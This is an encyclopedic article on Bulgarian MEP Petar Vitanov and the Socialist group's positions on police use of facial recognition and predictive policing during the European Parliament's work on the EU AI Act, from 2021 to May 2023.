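# Petar Vitanov and the Socialist group's positions on the EU AI Act

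## Petar Vitanov's role in the European Parliament and the AI Act proposal of 2021

Petar Vitanov is a Bulgarian politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024 with the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (the Socialist group), the Parliament's centre-left group. During those years the Parliament negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Members argued hard over police use of AI, especially facial recognition in crowds. Vitanov followed the proposal for the Socialist group in the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). He also wrote the Parliament's 2021 report on AI in policing and criminal justice.

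### Career and committee seats

Vitanov came to Brussels from the Bulgarian parliament. He worked in its administration as an expert on international relations from 2013 to 2017, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The National Assembly's archive page *Petar Boykov Vitanov* shows that he then held a seat for the Bulgarian Socialist Party until June 2019 and served on the foreign policy and defence committees. His party expelled him in February 2023, while the European Parliament's committees were still working on the AI Act. He stayed in the Socialist group, and under the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) a committee seat depends on the group alone. In April 2026 he returned to the Bulgarian parliament with Progressive Bulgaria, the coalition around Rumen Radev. It made him its floor leader on the first day, according to the news agency BTA's *52nd National Assembly's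 Inaugural Sitting* (2026). He still held that post on 24 November 2026, the date of Cross.bg's *Петър Витанов* (2026), an account of a television interview he gave.

His main committees had little to do with policing. CERRE's *Petar Vitanov*, a short biography published by the Brussels think tank on regulation while he was a member, lists three committee seats. He became the Socialist group's coordinator, or lead member, in the transport committee in 2022. He was also a full member of the environment committee, but only a substitute in LIBE.

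As a substitute member of LIBE, Vitanov had most of the rights of a full member but no guaranteed vote. Under Rule 209, substitutes may attend and speak at every committee meeting, but they may vote only when a full member from their group is absent. A committee may also choose its rapporteur, the member who drafts its report on a proposal, from among its permanent substitutes. The European Parliament's rules set no condition on whether a shadow rapporteur, who follows a report on behalf of a political group, is a full member or a substitute.

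He was very active in LIBE. Parltrack's *18 Shadow reports of Petar VITANOV*, a list on a website compiling the Parliament's records, has eleven reports from LIBE and two more, including the AI Act, that LIBE shared with another committee. Only four come from the transport committee. Several of the LIBE files concern the police and their data, including a directive on information exchange between member states' police forces and an agreement that lets Europol, the EU's police agency, exchange personal data with New Zealand's authorities. He was also shadow rapporteur for the Parliament's recommendation on a cooperation agreement with Interpol and for a set of regulations that connect the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors to its other databases.

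Parltrack records who held the role but not how much work it involved. Some of these files, such as an amendment to a visa agreement with Cabo Verde, probably took very little. But the police files are fair preparation for debating facial recognition, since they concern much the same question of which authority may look up whose data, in which database, and for what purpose.

### Rapporteurs, shadows and a joint committee

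Only the Commission can normally propose an EU law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on one text. In the Parliament, the President sends the proposal to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur's draft report consists mostly of amendments, with the Commission's wording in the left-hand column and the suggested wording in the right. For the AI Act, *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) was 161 pages long. Other members then table amendments, the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs look for compromises, and the committee votes.

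The committee's text goes next to the plenary, the full Parliament, which can approve, amend or reject the law. It can also send the matter back to the committee for negotiations with the Council. These negotiations, called trilogues, are closed meetings where the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording. The plenary normally votes once on the whole deal, although a political group can ask for votes on amendments instead. Most members therefore first consider many of the compromises when they can no longer easily change them, and the negotiators for the committee and the groups have considerable power over the details.

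A rapporteur works for the committee, while a shadow rapporteur works for a political group. Under Rule 55, the rapporteur prepares the report and presents it to the Parliament on behalf of the committee. A rapporteur who loses a committee vote must still present the text that won. Under the rules, a group may also name a shadow for each report to follow its progress and "find compromises within the committee on behalf of the group". The shadow does not draft the report, but has more freedom to press the group's own line.

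Under Rule 2, members of the Parliament exercise their mandate independently and take no binding instructions. An amendment from a shadow rapporteur is therefore good evidence of what the group's negotiator wanted, but weaker evidence of how the rest of the group would vote.

Usually one committee leads on a law, and others send it opinions. When parts of a law belong to different committees, the Parliament can use the associated committee procedure, a looser form of cooperation in which one committee still leads but must accept certain amendments from the other. The AI Act went through the rarer joint procedure of Rule 58. The Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, can order this procedure when a subject is of major importance and falls inseparably within the fields of several committees. It can do so only after someone has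 raised a question of competence, meaning which committee should handle the file, so there must have been some doubt or disagreement over the AI Act before the two committees came to share it.

The two committees were LIBE and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). The proposal's legal basis largely explains the pairing. The Commission based it on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise rules for the internal market, which is IMCO's field, and Article 16 allows it to make rules protecting people's personal data, which is LIBE's. Most of the proposal took the form of product law, setting the conditions under which companies could sell AI systems across the EU. But some of those systems would go to police forces and border guards, and the proposal also restricted what the police could do with them.

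The Parliament did not divide the work into a market part and a police part, although the Commission's wording suggested that split. A sentence in the Commission's recitals invoked Article 16 only for the rules on live biometric identification by the police. In their draft of April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache removed that sentence and added a recital that based the regulation on Article 16 more generally, on the ground that many AI systems process personal data. On that view, data protection concerns the entire law, so the two parts would have been hard to separate.

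Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialist group, was co-rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe, was co-rapporteur for LIBE. Their committees held a first joint exchange on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission had published its proposal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) contains statements by both men, released before the exchange. Benifei's covered safe systems, consumers and help for small companies, Tudorache's covered the balance between fundamental rights and competitiveness, and neither mentioned the police.

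Under the joint procedure, the two rapporteurs had to write a single draft, which the two committees examined and voted on together. Neither committee could exercise the rights of a lead committee alone. The IMCO rapporteur, Benifei, was a Socialist, but the LIBE rapporteur came from Renew, so Vitanov spoke for the Socialists in LIBE as shadow rapporteur. Parltrack lists him as a shadow on the joint report without saying for which committee, but he had no seat in IMCO.

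The group thus had two people working on the proposal. Benifei had to agree on a text with a liberal colleague and win a majority for it in two committees at once, while Vitanov could argue for the Socialists' positions in the committee whose remit included policing.

### The Commission's rule on biometric identification

The Commission published its proposal, which sorted AI systems by risk, on 21 April 2021. Article 5 would ban a short list of practices. A longer list of "high-risk" systems would be legal if their makers and users met certain duties, and most other AI would face few new obligations or none. The proposal banned some uses of biometric identification and classed others as high-risk, and much of the later dispute in the Parliament was about where to draw the line between the two.

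The Commission defined remote biometric identification as identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with those in a reference database, when the system's user does not know in advance whether a given person will be there. This covers a railway station camera that checks every passer-by against a list of wanted people, but not a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. The identification is "real-time" if capture, comparison and result follow one another without significant delay, and "post", or retrospective, otherwise. The Commission did not say how long a delay must be to count as significant.

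Article 5 prohibited the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, except where strictly necessary for three purposes. They could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They could also use it to look for the perpetrator or suspect of a serious crime if the law of the country concerned set a maximum sentence of at least three years for that crime.

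The last of these was by far the widest. The Commission defined serious crime using the 32 categories of offence from the European arrest warrant, the EU's system for handing suspects from one country to another. These include murder and terrorism, but also swindling and the forgery of administrative documents. The three-year threshold also refers to the longest sentence a court could impose, regardless of what the suspect is likely to receive. Police who wanted to use live facial recognition regularly would therefore not have needed a kidnapping or a bomb threat to justify it.

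The proposal attached several conditions to the exceptions. Police would have to weigh the harm they hoped to prevent against the consequences for everyone whose face the cameras would scan, and respect limits of time, place and persons. Each use would need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which had to be satisfied that the use was necessary and proportionate. In duly justified urgent cases, police could start without authorisation and apply for it during or after the use. The exceptions would apply only in member states that passed a national law with detailed rules, and each state could allow all three purposes, some of them, or none.

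So the ban was in practice closer to a licensing system that each government could choose to adopt. Its strictness would depend largely on the courts and authorities that gave permission, and on how often the police could plausibly claim that they had no time to ask. The ban also covered only law enforcement, so a shopping centre or football club with the same cameras remained under existing data protection law.

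The Commission classified retrospective identification systems as high-risk rather than banning them. Their makers would have to manage risks, test the quality of their data, keep logs and design the systems so that people could oversee them. At least two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The proposal did not require police to get authorisation from a court or restrict them to a list of permitted purposes. The Commission also allowed predictive policing software that estimates how likely a person is to offend or reoffend, but classified it as high-risk.

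In the railway station example, the requirements depended on when the police ran the software. To compare live footage with a database of suspects, they would have needed a serious crime, a national law and, except in an emergency, approval from a judge or independent authority. If they saved the footage and ran it through the same software the next morning, the AI Act would have required none of these, though other laws on police data still applied.

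The Commission gave two main reasons for treating live use as the more serious threat. Live surveillance may affect a large part of the population and leave people feeling constantly watched, which can discourage them from exercising rights such as freedom of assembly. It also has immediate effects, with little chance to check or correct a mistake before officers stop someone. The second reason does distinguish live use from later searches of recordings, since an investigator with a recording has time to check a match. The first applies almost equally to both, because someone deciding whether to join a demonstration has as much cause to worry about a search of the footage next week as about a camera that recognises her on the day.

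## The 2020–2021 report on AI in policing and criminal justice

LIBE took up police use of AI more than a year before the Commission published its proposal. Wahl (2020), in *EP LIBE*, describes a hearing on 20 February 2020 at which experts discussed facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing. That month a committee delegation also met police departments in the United States. Vitanov then drafted an own-initiative report, which the Parliament uses to state its view on a subject without making law.

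### From the draft to the vote

Members of LIBE tabled 204 amendments to his draft, according to Parltrack, and two other committees dealt with another 144 while preparing their opinions. Eighteen of the LIBE amendments were Vitanov's own, and Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* has their full wording. He wanted police forces to buy only software whose algorithms they could inspect, with a compulsory assessment of its effects on fundamental rights before use. He also warned that people trust such tools too readily because they look objective and scientific.

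None of the eighteen asked for a ban on a particular technology. Vitanov's draft already favoured banning applications that would result in mass surveillance, but some of the strongest passages in the final text began as other members' amendments. For example, the demand that the Commission enforce a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance first appeared, in almost the same words, among the amendments to the legal affairs committee's opinion. The final report is therefore good evidence of the positions Vitanov was willing to defend, but less reliable for identifying which ones he originated.

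LIBE adopted the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Paulic's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The plenary debated it on 4 October and the next day rejected amendments from members of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the Parliament. According to Mangin's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*, these amendments would have removed, among other things, the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. They were probably the three for which Parltrack lists roll-call votes, since those concerned the paragraphs on predictive policing, facial recognition and mass surveillance.

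The resolution of 6 October 2021 passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. About 55% of those taking part voted in favour, the same share as in LIBE. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, found that all but seven EPP members voted against it, while the Socialists, Renew and the Greens voted unanimously in favour.

### What the Parliament wanted banned and what it wanted suspended

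Agence Europe ran the story under the headline *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021), and the Socialist group announced a ban on the use of facial recognition by police and judicial authorities. The text Parliament adopted, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), is more complicated than either account suggests.

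| Practice | What the Parliament asked for | Exemptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of facial recognition to identify people | Suspension until four conditions hold | Identifying victims of crime |
| Police processing of biometric data, including faces, that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces | Ban | No definition of mass surveillance |
| Automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and other signals in public spaces | Permanent ban | None |
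| Police use of private face databases | Ban | None |
| AI predictions of who is likely to commit a crime | Opposition | No explicit call for a ban |
| Large-scale scoring of citizens | Support for a ban | None |
| The iBorderCtrl lie-detection project | Strong concern | No ban on the project by name |

The permanent ban in paragraph 26 covered recognising people in public by "other human features", meaning features other than the face, such as the way they walk. For facial recognition, paragraph 27 asked only for a moratorium on police systems that identify people. The moratorium would last until technical standards fully complied with fundamental rights, results were free of bias and discrimination, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic control, and there was empirical evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. The Parliament set no date and did not specify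 who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

Paragraph 31 makes the headline about a permanent ban easier to defend. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to ban any police processing of facial images that leads to mass surveillance in public. Members who thought that every live camera scanning a crowd amounts to mass surveillance could therefore read the resolution as a call for a full ban on live facial recognition. Others could reply that running a camera for two hours outside a stadium, with a short list of suspects, is not mass surveillance, and the text does not settle which reading is right.

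The moratorium was wider than the Commission's proposed prohibition. It applied to recorded as well as live footage, so police could not have searched the railway station's recordings the next morning either, and it had no exemption for finding suspects. The Parliament would have allowed verification, such as a border gate comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo, to continue if its harmful effects could be reduced and it met data protection requirements.

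The Parliament used Clearview AI as its example of a private face database. The company had collected more than three billion pictures, including some of EU citizens, from social networks and other websites, and the Parliament considered this collection illegal. Members wanted national governments to require their police forces to disclose whether they used Clearview AI or similar technology. They also cited the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and thought police use of such a service was probably inconsistent with EU data protection law.

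The report is less clear on predictive policing. Members opposed using AI to identify likely offenders by predicting the behaviour of individuals or groups from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. But in the same paragraph they stated that predictive policing "cannot constitute the sole basis for an intervention", which would make little sense if police could not use it at all. It is also unclear whether they opposed software that forecasts where burglaries will happen without identifying particular people.

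iBorderCtrl was a research project with EU funding that tested a "smart lie-detection system" in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Travellers answered a computer's questions in front of a webcam before their trip, and software analysed 38 small facial and bodily movements. Members expressed strong concern about it and asked the Commission to stop funding biometric projects likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance in public spaces. But someone answering questions on a webcam at home is not in a public space, so the ban that follows in the same paragraph would not obviously have covered the project that prompted it. Members came closer to an objection that fits when they noted, a paragraph earlier, that scientists dispute whether software can read emotions from eye movements or pupil size.

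### Safeguards for the remaining systems

The Parliament wanted to keep most police software legal under strict conditions. A person who could be held responsible would have to make every decision with legal effect. For the courts, members went further and wanted to ban AI that proposes judicial decisions. They also worried that the person in charge might simply approve whatever the computer recommends, so they asked for training that would give officials the knowledge and confidence to overrule it.

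Parliament adopted a stronger version of Vitanov's amendment on open algorithms. He had asked that at least the police be able to examine the software they bought. Under the final text, the judiciary and independent auditors have access too, and vendors may not keep the system closed by calling it proprietary. Parliament also recommended open-source software where possible.

Before using a system, an authority would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, with the help of civil society groups, and publish as much of the assessment as it could. An independent body would then regularly audit any system that could significantly affect people's lives and put the results in a public register. Police would disclose how often their tools produced false matches and missed true ones. Defendants would have access to the data collection and the AI's assessments. A suspect can hardly challenge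 a match in court without knowing how the software arrived at it.

### Vitanov's arguments and the evidence for them

In the debate, Vitanov first argued that the technology makes mistakes. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021) records him listing people who had lost social security benefits because of faulty software, and others whom police had arrested after a wrong facial match. He said the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. He cited the American Civil Liberties Union, which had told the US Congress in May 2019 that facial recognition made more errors with people of colour. In his view, good intentions did not help, because the technology's flaws remained whoever used it.

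The resolution has a similar list of groups that identification software disproportionately misidentifies, including ethnic minorities, women, children and the elderly, but gives no error rates. Its best argument about accuracy, which is in a recital and does not depend on bias, is that even a small rate of false positives can produce far more false alerts than correct ones when police use a system routinely. Suppose that 100,000 people pass the station camera in a day, ten of them are on the wanted list, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Officers will get about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones, so around nine in ten of the people they stop will be innocent.

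The argument about predictive policing was that police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happened. Software trained on those records may send officers back to the same districts, where they will record more offences, which will then be used to train the next version. The Parliament also cited evidence from the American trip, on which police in New York City and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had told the delegation that they had replaced predictive policing with community policing. Members noted that crime had then fallen.

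This evidence is weaker than it appears. In the committee amendment that introduced it, the two departments cited only a lack of effectiveness as their reason, while the findings of discriminatory impact and practical failure came from audits in Chicago and Los Angeles. The final text attributed all three reasons to New York and Cambridge. The claim about falling crime is also weak, since crime rates change for many reasons. It is hard to reconcile with the members' objection, in the same paragraph, that predictive software finds correlations and cannot establish causes.

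Vitanov's other arguments would hold even if the software made no mistakes. He shared the Commission's worry that people at demonstrations would no longer be anonymous in the crowd. He also argued that profiling people as criminals before they have done anything undermines the presumption of innocence. He placed fundamental rights ahead of technological progress and "even before security, because there cannot be any security without freedom". The resolution includes a related right not to be identified at all unless the law requires it for compelling and legitimate public interests.

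The two arguments lead to different policies. Concern about error and bias supports a moratorium that ends once the technology works. Only a permanent ban addresses the loss of anonymity, which better software makes worse. Vitanov used both arguments in *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, the S&D Group's statement after the vote. He called fundamental rights "unconditional - no ifs, no maybes" and then defended a moratorium for as long as the technology proved ineffective or led to discriminatory results. "Unconditional" was also stronger than the text he was defending, in which members repeatedly asked whether an interference with rights was necessary and proportionate.

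### The EPP's objections

Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member who spoke for the EPP, agreed that police use of AI should be restricted. But he wanted police to be able to use its full potential, including facial recognition in public spaces, provided that the law guaranteed fundamental rights and ruled out bias. He thought it was too easy to call for bans without considering what officers deal with in their work. He proposed judging each use in its context, with limits on time and place, democratic oversight and, where necessary, prior legal authorisation.

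His colleagues added to the argument. Jeroen Lenaers, from the Netherlands, warned against letting criminals profit from AI while the police cannot use it against them. Javier Zarzalejos, from Spain, opposed absolute prohibitions and said that the group's amendments relied on prior authorisation by a judge instead. Tomislav Sokol, from Croatia, wanted to limit facial recognition in public to essentially the three exceptions in the Commission's proposal, which was already before the Parliament.

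Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, gave the most concrete examples. She said that Dutch police had caught the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries within the hour, using road cameras and a fragment of a number plate. Police in one German state had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations, which she said would take a single officer more than 2,000 years to view. The moratorium would not have stopped police from reading number plates, sorting seized images or identifying the abused children. Fabienne Keller, a French member of Renew, gave an example that was harder for Vitanov to answer. She said that facial recognition had helped investigators to identify and find suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The moratorium would have ruled out that use because it identified suspects rather than victims.

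Johansson also responded to the argument that such systems make errors, saying that their accuracy had risen significantly in recent years and that an expert had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. Vitanov did not dispute her figures when he closed the debate. He replied that the EPP was proposing conditions for the use of "the same unreliable applications" to protect rights that were themselves unconditional. He asked his opponents to explain to a single mother in a poor neighbourhood why a computer regarded her children as potential criminals. According to the official record, he then urged members "not to reject" the amendments, but this was evidently a slip, because he went on to warn that they would change the spirit of the report.

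Benifei, Vitanov's Socialist colleague on the AI Act, spoke for the group and went further than the report. He wanted to delete all of the Commission's exceptions. On predictive policing, he argued that neither human supervision nor error-free data would be enough to protect constitutional guarantees, which ruled out the compromise the EPP was offering. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, praised the report as a middle way that would not obstruct useful police tools.

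### A majority on record

The resolution had no legal force, as Computer Weekly noted at the time, so the Commission did not have to change its proposal and police forces could keep using any tools that national and EU law allowed. Computer Weekly also reported that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, believed the resolution could influence the debates on the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, a German member of Renew, called the vote a signal for the coming law.

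The report changed the Parliament's position. In January 2021 the Parliament had only asked the Commission to assess a moratorium on facial recognition, according to Wahl's *EP Input on AI*. Nine months later it called for one, in a recorded vote against its largest group, the EPP. Negotiators of the AI Act now knew that a majority without the EPP was possible, and members who had voted in favour would find it harder to accept the Commission's exceptions without explaining why.

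Still, voting for a resolution commits MEPs to little. EDRi's *MEPs poised to vote blank cheque for Europol using AI tools* (2021), published later that month, criticised most of LIBE for staying silent on the AI tools of Europol, the EU's own police agency. The majority also depended on Renew, where Keller wanted police to keep facial recognition under strict control and the Spanish member Maite Pagazaurtundúa said she had doubts about the moratorium. Dragoş Tudorache, a shadow rapporteur on Vitanov's report, spoke for Renew in the debate. He rejected mass surveillance but wanted to invest in the technology "until it is good enough to serve our values".

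## Socialist amendments and the joint committee, 2022 to May 2023

In the October 2021 debate, Brando Benifei wanted to delete every exception to the Commission's ban on live facial recognition, while Dragoş Tudorache wanted to invest in the technology until it was good enough. As co-rapporteurs, they still had to sign a single draft, dated 20 April 2022. They wrote in their explanatory statement that the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree". These included a ban on predictive policing but not a new rule on remote biometric identification.

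### What the draft settled and what it left open

Amendment 76 in the draft would have added to Article 5 a ban on selling or using AI systems that assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, or that predict crimes by profiling people or assessing their personality or past criminal behaviour. The Commission had used much the same words to describe some of its high-risk systems, so the co-rapporteurs were mostly moving an existing category from the high-risk list to the prohibited list. They argued that such software violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence and is particularly likely to discriminate. In the 2021 resolution, the Parliament had opposed these predictions without clearly asking for a ban.

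The new prohibition covered software that assesses people. A program that uses the dates and addresses of past burglaries to map streets for police to patrol profiles nobody, so the draft probably would not have banned it. Yet such a program can keep sending officers back to the same districts, which was one of the main complaints in Vitanov's 2021 report.

The co-rapporteurs left the Commission's rule on biometric identification unchanged. Police could still use live systems for the three permitted purposes and search recordings under the high-risk rules. The draft defined a new category, "biometrics-based data", for information that software derives from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural signals, but attached no ban to it. The co-rapporteurs also kept lie detectors and emotion-detection tools among the high-risk police systems. They wanted public authorities to register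 their use of high-risk systems in an EU database.

The two committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reports that Tudorache asked his colleagues to support the ban on predictive systems, and that several Socialists said they would table amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, warned against rules that would hinder the development of AI.

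### A ban without exceptions

Members tabled about 3,000 amendments. Parltrack credits Vitanov with 336, but its totals for each member include amendments co-signed with colleagues, so the figure does not show how many he wrote. For example, Amendment 314 appears in both Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* and its *279 Amendments of Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Sippel was a German Socialist in LIBE, and López Aguilar, from Spain, chaired the committee.

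López Aguilar's list contains the most far-reaching Socialist proposals on policing. They are good evidence of what Socialists in LIBE wanted from the negotiations Vitanov was conducting for them. But the list omits the other signatories' names, and it is not evidence that Vitanov drafted any of the amendments himself.

Many of the amendments rewrite recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a ban itself has to be in an article, in this case Article 5. The recitals give the reasons for each ban.

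Amendment 371 removed the distinction between live and retrospective identification. It defined a remote biometric identification system as any AI system that recognises human features and identifies people by comparing their biometric data with a database. López Aguilar also dropped two of the Commission's conditions, that the identification happens at a distance and that the user does not know in advance whether the person will be there. Without them, the definition could cover an office entry system that compares each face with a list of employees, although the term still included the word "remote", which a court would have had to interpret.

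Amendment 447 then called for a ban on selling or using these systems. The ban would have covered private and online spaces as well as public ones. The online part would probably have applied to an investigator who searches social network pictures for a face from the railway station's recording, which is how Clearview AI's service works.

In Amendment 447, the Socialists also replaced the Commission's point about the immediate effects of live identification with an argument that inaccurate systems may give results biased by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. They added that there was "little difference" between the risks that live and later use pose to people's rights. This claim is convincing for the risks to demonstrators but less so for the risk of wrongful arrest, since a recording leaves time to check a match.

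López Aguilar also deleted the recitals that explained the Commission's three exceptions, the limits on their use and the need for authorisation. This made the Socialist amendments stricter in one respect than the 2021 resolution, whose moratorium had exempted the identification of victims. Amendment 447 had no exemption, even for a missing child.

Amendment 456 gives the evidence on accuracy, citing poor images from border gates and security cameras, changes in people's faces over time, and research showing that face recognition algorithms perform considerably worse on children than on adults. The finding about children weakens the most sympathetic case for live facial recognition, the search for missing children. But the amendment uses these faults to justify a ban and, as in the 2021 debate, faults that better software might fix support only a moratorium.

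### Predictions about places and emotions

The Socialists proposed Amendment 440 to close the gap in the draft's ban on predictive policing. It covered any forecast, profile or risk score that police produce by analysing data or by profiling "natural groups or locations". "Natural groups" is probably a slip for "natural persons, groups", since the rest of the sentence also concerns discrimination against persons. The inclusion of "locations" would bring the burglary map under the ban.

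The amendment also extended the ban from crimes to "other criminalised social behaviour", without defining the phrase. Its reasons were almost the same as those in the co-rapporteurs' draft, so they fit the new part poorly. Using software to mark a street as likely to have burglaries does not treat any particular resident as guilty. The better objection is discrimination, because residents will face more police checks based on where they live.

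Benifei tabled a shorter amendment of his own. Amendment 442, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, repeats the recital he had written with Tudorache but changes "individual risk-assessment" to "individual or place-based risk-assessment". He was asking for the ban on predictions about people, which the two had proposed in a joint text two months earlier, to cover places as well. This suggests that the April draft was the most he could get Tudorache to agree to at the time and that he did not think it was enough.

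Amendment 460 listed three scientific problems with systems said to detect emotions or honesty: people do not show an emotion through the same facial movements every time, the same movement can accompany different emotions, and culture and context affect both. People can also practise fooling such systems. López Aguilar therefore wanted to prohibit AI lie detectors and similar tools for detecting a person's emotional state or trustworthiness, which the co-rapporteurs had left legal as high-risk systems. His wording would fit iBorderCtrl, the border project that had worried members in 2021, much better than a ban on surveillance in public spaces does.

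### Several Socialist texts

The Socialists did not table one common set of amendments. They differed, for example, on the first recital, which states the purpose of the whole law. In the Commission's text, the purpose was to improve the internal market, while also pursuing health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests. In Amendment 314, López Aguilar and Sippel put ensuring a high level of protection for fundamental rights, health, safety, the environment and the EU's values first, followed by helping innovation and the market. Benifei kept the market first in his Amendment 316, which is close to the co-rapporteurs' draft but adds the environment.

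The choice could matter in court because a judge interpreting an unclear rule on police software may consider the law's purpose. If that purpose is mainly to protect rights, the judge has a stronger reason to read a ban broadly.

Socialists on other committees had their own versions. The European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022) contains a rewrite of the same recital that Ibán García del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken, René Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques tabled in the legal affairs committee in March 2022. In the industry committee, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Socialist, tabled amendments explicitly "on behalf of the S&D Group" (European Parliament, 2022). That heading is unusual among these examples, so other amendments by Socialists may not represent the position of the whole group.

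Benifei's amendments also show that the group's interests went well beyond policing. Amendment 325 would have protected national labour law, collective agreements and the right to strike from any effect of the AI Act, and left the Commission free to propose a separate law on AI at work. He wanted to ban social scoring by private bodies as well as public authorities. Amendment 402 would have applied the Act to military AI that also had civilian uses. Three other amendments concerned AI's carbon footprint, including a demand that data centres run without carbon emissions by January 2050.

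Amendment 391, one of López Aguilar's less prominent changes, was closer to Vitanov's work on police data. The Commission had exempted foreign authorities and international organisations when they used AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. The amendment removed that exemption from the recitals and extended the law to foreign systems that affect people in the EU. Police forces often exchange information across borders, so a strict rule for European police would be somewhat less effective if a partner abroad could run the search and send back the result.

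The joint draft already had a chapter on remedies for people harmed by AI. Benifei had also announced in the May debate that he would ask for an impact assessment that took better account of vulnerable people and groups. The title of Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* indicates that the need for such assessments was prominent when the committees discussed the amendments on 30 June. The text the groups had agreed by May 2023 required an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

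### Vitanov's work with Benifei

The European Parliament's minutes of that meeting on 30 June 2022 are the clearest record of how the two Socialists divided their work. Benifei opened the discussion for IMCO and Tudorache followed for LIBE. Vitanov spoke later for LIBE, after Tom Vandenkendelaere and Voss of the EPP, and Svenja Hahn of Renew spoke next for IMCO. The Socialists and Renew, which each had a co-rapporteur in one committee, thus each had another member speak for the other committee.

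The meeting lasted 59 minutes, or little more than a second for each amendment, so it can only have been an exchange of general positions. The minutes list the speakers but not what they said. The detailed bargaining took place elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Proposed AI Act amendments would add biometric data to ‘high-risk’ criteria* reported that by December 2022 the co-rapporteurs had put forward a tenth set of amendments, which covered the criteria for high-risk systems.

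Amendments 440 and 447, the proposed bans on predictive policing and remote identification, appear on both Benifei's and López Aguilar's lists. So do three others, on the law's relation to other EU rules, the harms AI can cause and the principles it should respect. Benifei most likely signed them together with the Socialists in LIBE. The shared amendments are good evidence of cooperation across the two committees, but they do not show who wrote the texts or what part Vitanov had in them.

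Benifei's signature was politically valuable. *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, a review of the amendments by Reclaim Your Face, which campaigns against such surveillance, named him among the members who wanted the most comprehensive ban. The campaign also noted that he was one of the two people responsible for the Parliament's position. Benifei still needed Tudorache's agreement and a majority, but Vitanov did not have to persuade a reluctant rapporteur from his own group to support a full ban.

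By the summer of 2022, Renew had also moved closer to the Socialists' position. Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands* reported that the Liberals were joining the Social Democrats and Greens in pressing for a permanent ban on biometric recognition. The alliance that had passed the 2021 resolution was therefore forming again, this time over a binding law.

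### The vote of 11 May 2023

The groups agreed on most of the text before the committees voted, but not on live biometric identification. The EPP had long opposed a ban in the Parliament's negotiations, according to Agence Europe's later article *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The committees therefore voted separately on the ban. Before the vote, Benifei called it "a point that is not part of the compromise", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

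The separate vote suited both sides. EPP members could oppose the ban and still support the rest of the law, which they had helped negotiate. The Socialists and their allies could try to pass the ban with the votes they had, without weakening it to gain EPP support.

The committees adopted the ban in their report, which the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May. The report's main provisions on policing and biometrics differed from those in the earlier texts as follows.

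| Use of AI | Co-rapporteurs' draft, April 2022 | Socialist amendments, June 2022 | Committees' text, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban, also in private and online spaces | Ban without exceptions |
| Searches of recordings | High-risk | Ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with judicial authorisation |
| Predicting crime | Ban on profiling people and groups | Ban, also for locations | Ban on profiling people and groups, including by a person's location |
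| Detecting emotions | High-risk in policing | Ban on lie detectors and similar tools | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |

The committees also prohibited systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. Another new ban would stop companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. In 2021 the Parliament had asked for a ban on police use of such databases.

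The committees went further than the Commission's proposal on live identification by removing the three exceptions and extending the ban beyond law enforcement. Under their version, for example, a football club could not have scanned the crowd at its gates for banned supporters.

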